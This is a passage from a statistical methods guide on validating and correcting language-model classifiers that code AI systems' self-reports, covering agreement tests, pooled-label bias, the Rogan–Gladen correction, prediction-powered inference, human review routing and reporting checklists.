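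They also concede that the test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the human coders. Every method that uses human labels as the reference has this limitation, and shared errors are easy to make when coding self-reports. If tired coders and the classifier both count "I'd be delighted to help" as a report of positive feeling, the classifier will match the coders perfectly and pass every test. One partial safeguard is to write a few dozen answers whose codes follow directly from the codebook and check whether the coders and the classifier code them correctly.

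A classifier can pass when all coders are pooled and still agree poorly with some of them. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed with all coders pooled, but only one, Gemma 3 12B, passed in each of 13 demographic groups. For self-reports, the groups to test separately may be coders who think AI experience is possible and coders who rule it out.

### Problems with a single pooled label

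Many validation studies compare the classifier with a single label that combines the human codes, usually the majority code or the median score. This can make the classifier look better than individual coders when it isn't.

Suppose there are two codes and each of three people is independently right on 80 percent of answers. Any two of them agree on 68 percent. Their majority code is right on 90 percent, because it is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. A classifier that is also right on 80 percent agrees with the majority code on 74 percent. A fourth person with the same accuracy would also agree with it on 74 percent, so the difference between 74 and 68 does not show that the classifier outperforms people.

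*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in three published studies of models that judge software documentation and code. In one, six people rated how well short notes on code changes explained why the changes were made. On the notes that divided the raters, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the median rating, while the raters had an alpha of 0.40 with one another. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, the human figure rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

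Selecting only disputed items also distorts the comparison between the model and human raters. The raters will agree poorly on items chosen because they disagreed, whereas the model's ratings played no part in the selection. GPT-4-turbo seemed much better than the raters on code summaries where all three raters differed. He et al. then put one rater in the model's place and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. That rater appeared to beat the other two by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for another. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

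They recommend comparing each person with the pooled label of the others, and reporting results separately for answers with high, partial and low human agreement. With six or more coders, half can identify the disputed answers and the other half can supply the labels. For a single summary score, they propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, on which 0 means random scoring and 1 means agreeing with individual people as well as they agree with one another. The score gives more weight to items on which people agree. The disputed notes made up half of the items but only 17 percent of the weight, so a study of hedged answers should not rely on this score, because it would give those answers little weight.

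Pooling has a deeper problem when an answer has more than one reasonable code. For example, a careful coder might accept both "affirmation" and "hedge" for "I notice something that functions like curiosity", but the form allows only one. Another coder with the same opinion may pick the other code, and the classifier may consistently favor one of them. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, prove that these single choices don't contain enough information to determine which codes the coders would have accepted, unless the instructions include an option for every combination.

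Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with eight models and 11 rating tasks. In a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when people and models had to choose one label. When the comparison allowed for every label a rater would accept, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions matched people's 30 percent less well than Mistral's did. The human data behind this result are partly simulated, because the researchers had only people's single choices and assumed various rates at which someone who had chosen one label would also have accepted the other. The result therefore shows that rankings can reverse under plausible assumptions, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

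They make four recommendations:

- Write instructions that settle the ambiguous cases, for example with a "maybe" option and a rule for when to use it.
- Where that is impossible, let people and the classifier mark every code they consider reasonable, and compare how often each code appears among the marks.
- If single-choice labels already exist, collect both kinds of label for a small subset, and use it to estimate what the other coders would have accepted. In their experiments, 100 such answers worked almost as well as complete data.
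- If only single choices are available, compare the whole distribution of human labels with the classifier's, using a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence, instead of comparing majority labels.

A hedge code only partly follows the first recommendation, because an answer can still fall between "hedge" and "affirmation". Marking every reasonable code for each answer would probably suit self-reports better, and it would let users of the data decide how to treat doubtful answers. A team looking for distress could read every answer for which distress is a reasonable code, while a team studying affirmations could count only answers for which affirmation is the only reasonable code.

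### What the codes are for

Guerdan and colleagues also measured performance separately for filtering out individual texts and for estimating how common a property is. In one task, choosing a model by its general agreement with people led to an estimate that was off by 28 percentage points more than the best available model's. The errors that matter for self-reports also depend on how the classifier will be used.

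Ranking models by affirmation rate requires surprisingly little accuracy if the classifier errs equally on all of them. In that case

reported difference = true difference × (recall + specificity − 1)

If the worked example's classifier has the same recall (0.80) and specificity (0.95) for every model, it shrinks the differences between models to three quarters of their true size but keeps the models in order. The order can change if the error rates differ between models. Suppose two models have true rates of 5 and 8 percent, and recall is 0.80 for both. If specificity is 0.925 for the first and 0.95 for the second, the classifier reports 11.1 and 11.0 percent, which reverses their order. Even with 400 human-coded non-affirmations per model, the margin of error on a difference in specificity is about three points. A study of that size can distinguish models that rarely affirm from models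 that often do, but it can't rank models with similar rates.

A rate for publication has to be right in itself. The count is correct when false alarms and misses balance, which happens when precision equals recall, because

reported rate / true rate = recall / precision

In the worked example, recall divided by precision is 0.80 / 0.46, so the reported rate is about 1.75 times the true rate of 5 percent. At the same recall, specificity would have to be at least 0.979 to bring the reported rate within one percentage point of the true rate. Researchers can also use the gold set to correct the reported rate instead of requiring a better classifier.

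Searching for rare reports of distress makes recall the priority. Suppose 100,000 conversations contain 100 answers that people would code as reports of distress. A second, broader prompt tells the classifier to flag anything that might be one:

| | Original prompt | Broader prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Reports found | 80 | 95 |
| Reports missed | 20 | 5 |
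| False alarms | 4,995 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 1.6% | 0.9% |

Either precision would be hopeless for a published rate. For a search, the relevant figure is that the broader prompt finds 15 more reports at the price of 4,995 more false alarms, or 333 for each extra report. At 20 seconds per answer, that is just under two hours of reading. Decision theory gives a general rule. Flag an answer if its probability of being a real report exceeds

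cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a report is 50 times as bad as reading one answer needlessly, anything with a probability above 2 percent is worth flagging.

### A missed report against a false one

The hard part is deciding how bad it is for the classifier to miss a report of distress. It is uncertain whether the model has welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for it, and whether the report reflects its actual state. Even a correctly coded report matters for the model's own sake only if both are true.

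If some AI systems have welfare, a missed report could leave a harmful condition in place across millions of conversations. The model may have no other way to signal it, and nobody would look for a problem that the classifier had coded as absent. Even people who doubt that the model has welfare have some reason to care about misses, because a model that expresses mounting despair over a number puzzle is malfunctioning and its developer would want to know.

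False reports also do harm, and they do more as they spread. Within a research team, they waste time and make readers less attentive to the next flagged answer. In public, they can persuade people that a system is suffering when the classifier misclassified a figure of speech, and divert money and concern from people and animals whose suffering is not in doubt. A developer might respond by training the model not to use the flagged phrases. This achieves little if the model has no welfare, and otherwise may remove the evidence of a problem without fixing its cause.

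Putting numbers on these concerns clarifies the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance that a model has welfare, and a 10 percent chance that, if so, a given report reflects real distress. Each additional report then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reflecting real distress, and the broader prompt requires about 1,850 hours of reading for each one that does. Some people would consider that worthwhile given how many conversations a model has, and others would spend the money elsewhere. Because the probabilities are guesses, people can justify almost any threshold by adjusting them.

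It is easier to agree on how much evidence each action needs. Having someone read an answer costs little and commits nobody to anything further, so even a sceptic with a limited budget can reasonably accept a low threshold for flagging. Announcing that a model is distressed, or retraining it, has serious consequences and is hard to undo, so it should require much stronger evidence than the code a classifier assigns.

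### A decision table

The requirements below are based on reasoned judgement, not an established standard, and the numbers are open to debate. The requirements assume that human coders agree reasonably well on the code. If alpha among human coders is below about 0.667, the team should revise the codebook before testing any classifier.

| Use of the codes | Most harmful error | Let the classifier code alone if | Otherwise |
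|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models by affirmation rate | Error rates that differ between models | The largest plausible difference in error rates could not reorder the models | Report broad groups, or have people code the close cases |
| Publishing a rate | False alarms and misses that don't balance | The interval for the classifier's bias is smaller than any difference the paper interprets | Publish a corrected or human-coded rate |
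| Searching for rare reports of distress | Misses | The lower end of the interval for recall is at least 0.90, and people read everything it flags | Broaden the prompt, or have people read the riskiest conversations in full |
| Claiming publicly that a model reported distress | False alarms | Never | Two people read each answer independently and agree |

The alt-test and the AltRA-Test can supplement the ranking and publication rows if the team chooses the margin beforehand and tests each code separately. Neither test can replace the requirement in the middle column, because a classifier can pass and still give a biased rate or miss many reports.

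The recall requirement for distress is hard to meet. If human coders find 30 reports of distress and the classifier flags all of them, its true recall could still be as low as about 90 percent. At one report per 1,000 answers, a random sample would need about 30,000 answers to contain 30 reports. Teams will usually have to sample from conversations likely to provoke distress, such as ones with repeated rejection or abuse, but the recall they measure there may not hold for distress in ordinary exchanges.

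## Using an imperfect classifier: corrected rates and human review

A classifier that is too inaccurate to code alone can still save some human coding. If a study only needs a rate, researchers can use the gold set to correct the classifier's count. If the study needs the right code for every answer, people have to read the answers the classifier is likely to get wrong.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

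The classifier in the worked example reports 8.75 percent affirmations, while people find 5 percent. If p is the true rate, the earlier formula for the reported rate can be rearranged as

reported rate = (1 − specificity) + p × (recall + specificity − 1)

The first term is the rate the classifier would report if there were no affirmations at all. Solving for p gives

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

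For the worked example, the corrected rate is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75, or 5 percent. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) because the share of positive tests in a medical screening programme is a poor estimate of the share of people who are ill.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags affirmations and other answers equally often, in which case no correction is possible.

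The corrected rate can fall below zero. If the same classifier gave a rate of 4 percent for some model, the formula would give −1.3 percent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero when correcting the rate at which a classifier labels pairs of items from different reviews as similar. Setting them to zero is reasonable if the model has almost no affirmations, but a negative result may also mean that the specificity estimate is wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one specificity from only three human labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative. It's safer to publish the negative figure next to the zero.

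### Correcting two conditions with the same error rates

The correction only works if the recall and specificity apply to the answers being corrected. In the earlier example of differential error, the true rate is 5 percent under both prompts, but the classifier's specificity is 0.95 for prompt A and 0.70 for prompt B. The corrected rates depend on which error rates the researchers use:

| Error rates used | Prompt A | Prompt B | Gap |
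|---|---|---|---|
| None (rates as reported) | 8.75% | 32.5% | 24 points |
| Prompt A's, for both prompts | 5% | 37% | 32 points |
| Pooled from both prompts (specificity 0.825) | −14% | 24% | 38 points |
| Each prompt's own | 5% | 5% | 0 points |

Using the same error rates across prompts makes the false difference larger than it was without correction, because the formula divides the gap by J, which is less than 1. Pooled error rates give an impossible rate for prompt A, which makes the mistake detectable, but using prompt A's error rates throughout gives results that look plausible.

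*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure in real data. Two judge models marked Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to exam questions, and Fiedler compared the results with the answer key. In biology, the answer key showed that Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using each model's own error rates gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

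Biology was an extreme case, and checking J for each model would have revealed the problem. The mathematics questions are more worrying because the two values of J did not differ significantly and the models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A non-significant difference in J is therefore not enough to justify sharing error rates, especially between models that are nearly tied.

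### Why the corrected interval is wider

Recall and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human codes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + p² × recall × (1 − recall)/m₁] / J²

Here r is the reported rate among n answers that only the classifier has coded, p is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of non-affirmations and affirmations in the gold set.

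Suppose people code a random 400 of the 2,000 answers and find 20 affirmations. If recall and specificity were known exactly, the corrected rate of 5 percent would have a margin of error of 1.8 points. With both estimated from the gold set, the margin is 3.5 points. Most of the increase comes from specificity, since 95 percent of the answers are non-affirmations and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. Under prompt B, where J is only 0.5, the margin would be about 10 points. (These margins, and those below, treat the 2,000 answers as a sample of what the models would say if asked again.)

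The human codes alone would give a more precise estimate than the corrected rate. Twenty affirmations in 400 random answers give 5 percent, with a margin of 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a classifier must be for the correction to improve on human codes alone. If recall and specificity are equal and the classifier has coded a very large number of answers, both must be at least about 0.85 when half the answers are affirmations, and about 0.96 when 5 percent are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot replies, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

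A bootstrap can include all this uncertainty in the final interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resamples the papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values of recall and specificity and recalculating the corrected rate. A self-report study could do the same with prompts instead of papers. Resampling only the classifier's codes will make the interval too narrow.

### Prediction-powered inference

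Prediction-powered inference avoids dividing by J. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the classifier's rate and subtract its average error, measured on the human-coded answers:

estimate = classifier's rate on the uncoded answers − (classifier's rate on the coded answers − human rate on the coded answers)

The human-coded answers must be a random sample of the collection, and the researchers must not have used them to tune the classifier. If both conditions hold, the correction works however biased the classifier is. If a comparison covers several models or prompts, each one needs its own random sample. Differential error then doesn't bias the comparison, because the classifier's bias is measured separately for each model or prompt.

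Suppose the 400 coded answers happen to include more affirmations than usual. Human coders find 26 affirmations (6.5 percent), and the classifier flags 42 answers (10.5 percent), including 21 of those 26. The classifier flagged 175 of all 2,000 answers, so it flagged 133 of the other 1,600 (8.3 percent). The corrected estimate is 8.3 − (10.5 − 6.5) = 4.3 percent.

That is closer to the truth than 6.5 percent, but partly by luck. The method's margin of error here is typically 2.7 points, still wider than the 2.1 points from human codes alone. The classifier disagrees with people on 5.75 percent of answers, and only 5 percent of answers are affirmations, so its errors are harder to estimate than the rate itself.

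Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the classifier only as much influence as it deserves:

estimate = human rate on the coded answers + λ × (classifier's rate on the uncoded answers − classifier's rate on the coded answers)

The formula gives the human rate when λ = 0 and the original estimate when λ = 1. The best value of λ is the covariance between the human and classifier codes, divided by the variance of the classifier's codes and multiplied by the uncoded share of the collection. In the example, λ is 0.39, so the estimate is 6.5 + 0.39 × (8.3 − 10.5) = 5.6 percent. The formula lowers the estimate because the sample had a higher share of flagged answers than the rest of the collection, which suggests that the sample also had too many affirmations.

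| Method | Estimate from this sample | Typical margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human codes only | 6.5% | ±2.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.6% | ±3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.3% | ±2.7 points |
| The same, with the best λ | 5.6% | ±1.8 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this ordering of the last three methods holds generally for two-way codes in large samples. When λ is set to its best value, no other method that makes equally weak assumptions can do better using only the human and classifier codes.

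### How much human coding this saves

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when the uncoded collection is very large, the share of human codes saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic scores. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb. In the worked example the squared correlation is 0.33, so a classifier with 94 percent raw agreement would save at most a third of the human coding. With only 2,000 answers in all, the formula in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* implies that about 285 human codes plus the classifier would match the precision of 400 human codes alone. Under prompt B the squared correlation is 0.05, so the classifier is hardly worth running.

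Angelopoulos and colleagues found similar or larger reductions in the number of human labels needed in other fields. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels when they also used an image model's predictions, and 449 when they didn't. Across their six examples, the reduction ranged from 15 to 60 percent. When they treated the predictions as correct, their confidence intervals missed the true value every time.

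Adding a poor judge's verdicts to human votes may not make an estimate more precise. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people prefer Claude Opus 4 to three other models, using 41 to 49 human votes per comparison and the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 on the rest. The 90 percent intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction and 27 to 30 points wide with the best λ. The usual formula, applied to the human votes alone, gives intervals 23 to 26 points wide. J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so the judges' verdicts added little information, and estimating λ from so few votes may have widened the intervals.

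One advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the gold set can contain a different share of affirmations from the collection. Suppose a team reuses an old gold set in which half the answers are affirmations. The classifier would report 42.5 percent there, which is 7.5 points too low. Prediction-powered inference in its original form would add those 7.5 points to the new reported rate of 8.75 percent, giving 16.25 percent. Rogan–Gladen would still give 5 percent, provided recall and specificity had not changed. This is a strong assumption for self-reports, because both change with the share of hedged answers. A new random sample is better if the team has the resources to code one.

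### Design-based supervised learning

Prediction-powered inference in the form above needs a simple random sample, which is an inefficient way to find rare affirmations. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) present in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, also works with stratified samples. Researchers have to know each answer's chance of being selected for human coding, which must be above zero but may depend on the code the classifier assigned.

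The method gives every answer a corrected value and averages the values:

value = prediction + weight × (human code − prediction) if a person coded the answer, and just the prediction otherwise

The human code is 1 for an affirmation and 0 for anything else. The weight is the answer's sampling weight. The prediction is a statistical model's estimate of the probability of affirmation, based on the classifier's code and any other known features of the answer. Egami and colleagues split the collection into parts and predict each part with a model fitted to the others, so that an answer's own human code doesn't influence its prediction.

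In the stratified sample described earlier, people coded 100 of the classifier's 225 hedges and found eight affirmations, so the prediction for every hedge is 0.08 and the weight is 2.25. (For simplicity, this skips the splitting step.)

| Answers the classifier coded as hedges | Number | Value of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not read by a person | 125 | 0.08 | 10.0 |
| Human code: affirmation | 8 | 0.08 + 2.25 × 0.92 = 2.15 | 17.2 |
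| Human code: anything else | 92 | 0.08 − 2.25 × 0.08 = −0.10 | −9.2 |
| **Total** | 225 | | 18.0 |

Adding the 80 affirmations among the flagged answers brings the total to 98, or 4.9 percent. Ordinary sampling weights gave the same result because the prediction is identical for every answer in a group. The method becomes more precise when the predictions distinguish answers within a group, for instance by using an answer's length or whether it states uncertainty.

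The stratified design matters more here than the statistical model. With 375 human codes, the design would typically give a margin of about 1.2 points, compared with 1.8 points for 400 human codes from a random sample and the best λ. This calculation includes two affirmations that the classifier coded as denials. If a sample happens to contain neither, the estimate will look more certain than it is.

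Egami and colleagues designed the method for regressions, so a study could use it to estimate how the chance of an affirmation varies with model, prompt and question, even if the classifier's errors also vary with them. In one of their simulations, using labels that were 90 percent accurate without correction gave 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true coefficient only 40 percent of the time.

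They also estimated simple rates in 17 text-classification tasks with 100 human labels each. On misinformation, the language model was right on 77.6 percent of texts, but its raw rate was off by nine points. The 95 percent interval around the raw rate contained the true rate in 0.6 percent of trials, compared with 96.2 percent for the corrected interval. The typical error fell from 5.0 points with human labels alone to 4.3 with the correction, so matching the human-only error would take about a quarter fewer human labels. For toxicity, where the model was right on only 56.6 percent of texts, the error fell from 5.0 to 4.9 points.

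### Sending the difficult answers to people

A corrected rate doesn't say which answers are affirmations. A team that wants to quote affirmations, follow up reports of distress or publish a coded dataset needs human codes for the answers the classifier is most likely to get wrong. Three signs can identify many of them:

- The answer is hedged, according to the classifier's code or a list of hedging phrases.
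- The classifier has low confidence, measured by the probability it assigns to its code or by how often the code changes between runs.
- Two classifiers give different codes.

In the worked example, 400 of the 2,000 answers state uncertainty, and these contain 97 of the classifier's 115 errors. If people code those 400 and the classifier codes the rest, the total is 112 affirmations, or 5.6 percent instead of 8.75 percent. Having people also check the 72 remaining answers that the classifier flagged removes 15 more false alarms. This leaves three missed affirmations among the 1,528 answers that look like plain denials.

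If the classifier makes a confident error on an unhedged answer and a second classifier makes the same error, none of the three signs will catch it. People should therefore also code a random share of the answers that seem safe. A sample of 200 from the 1,528 would probably contain none of the three misses, and even if it contained none, the full set could still have as many as about 23. But if the classifier began misreading a new phrase and missed 75 affirmations, the sample would contain about ten of them.

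*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* also argues against leaving the easy answers entirely to the model. In one example, the squared correlation between model and human ratings is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The cheapest design that matches the precision of 200 human ratings needs 94, including 33 from the half the model predicts well. In the paper's comparisons, varying the share of human ratings in this way saved at most 13 percent over using the same share everywhere. Routing selected answers to people therefore mainly helps get individual codes right, and it may improve the estimate of a rate only slightly unless the code is rare.

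Three rules keep the results usable:

- Coders should receive the difficult and the random answers in one shuffled list, without the classifier's codes.
- To calculate a rate, the difficult answers get a weight of 1 and the 200 random ones a weight of 7.64 (1,528/200).
- Error rates from the difficult answers do not apply to the others.

### When to code a fresh gold set

A gold set goes out of date when the answers, the question or the codebook changes. Changing the classifier creates less work because the human codes stay valid.

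| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model under study, or a retrained version of the old one | Have people code a new sample of its answers. |
| New question or prompt | Check that the codebook covers the new kinds of answer, then code a new sample. |
| New codebook or changed definition | Recode the old gold set, or replace it. |
| New classifier version, prompt or settings | Rerun the classifier on the existing gold set and recalculate all error rates. |

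A new model needs its own human-coded sample even if the question and the classifier stay the same, because the classifier may judge answers in that model's style differently, as Mistral Large did with Gemma's biology answers. A new classifier can be tested on the old answers because, as Fiedler notes, the human labels don't depend on which classifier is used. This no longer holds if the team has used those answers for tuning, or if the gold set has been public long enough that the new classifier could have been trained on it.

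Commercial models can change without any action by the user. A team that codes answers over several months should use a fixed version if the provider offers one, and otherwise rerun the gold set periodically. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large Language Model Hacking* that the choice of model and prompt can introduce both systematic bias and random error into text annotation. Because rerunning the gold set costs almost nothing, the team should do it even after a small update.

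### What a paper should disclose

Several items below come from Fiedler's proposed checklist for studies that use judge models. The others follow from the problems described in earlier sections.

- **Classifier:** the exact version, full prompt, settings and dates of use, and how many other models and prompts the researchers tried.
- **Gold set:** how they drew it, how many answers it contains for each model and condition, the sampling weights, and whether any of it served for tuning.
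- **Coders:** who they were, what they could see, and how well they agreed before discussion.
- **Errors:** the full table of human against classifier codes, with recall and specificity for each model or condition and intervals for the differences.
- **Rates:** the reported rate next to the corrected one, the method of correction, and whether any conditions shared error rates.
- **Intervals:** which sources of uncertainty they include, such as the choice of answers, the estimated error rates and repeated runs of the classifier.
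- **Human review:** the rule for sending answers to people, the share sent, and the errors found in the random share of the rest.
- **Data:** the answers, every coder's labels and the classifier's codes, or the reason for withholding them.
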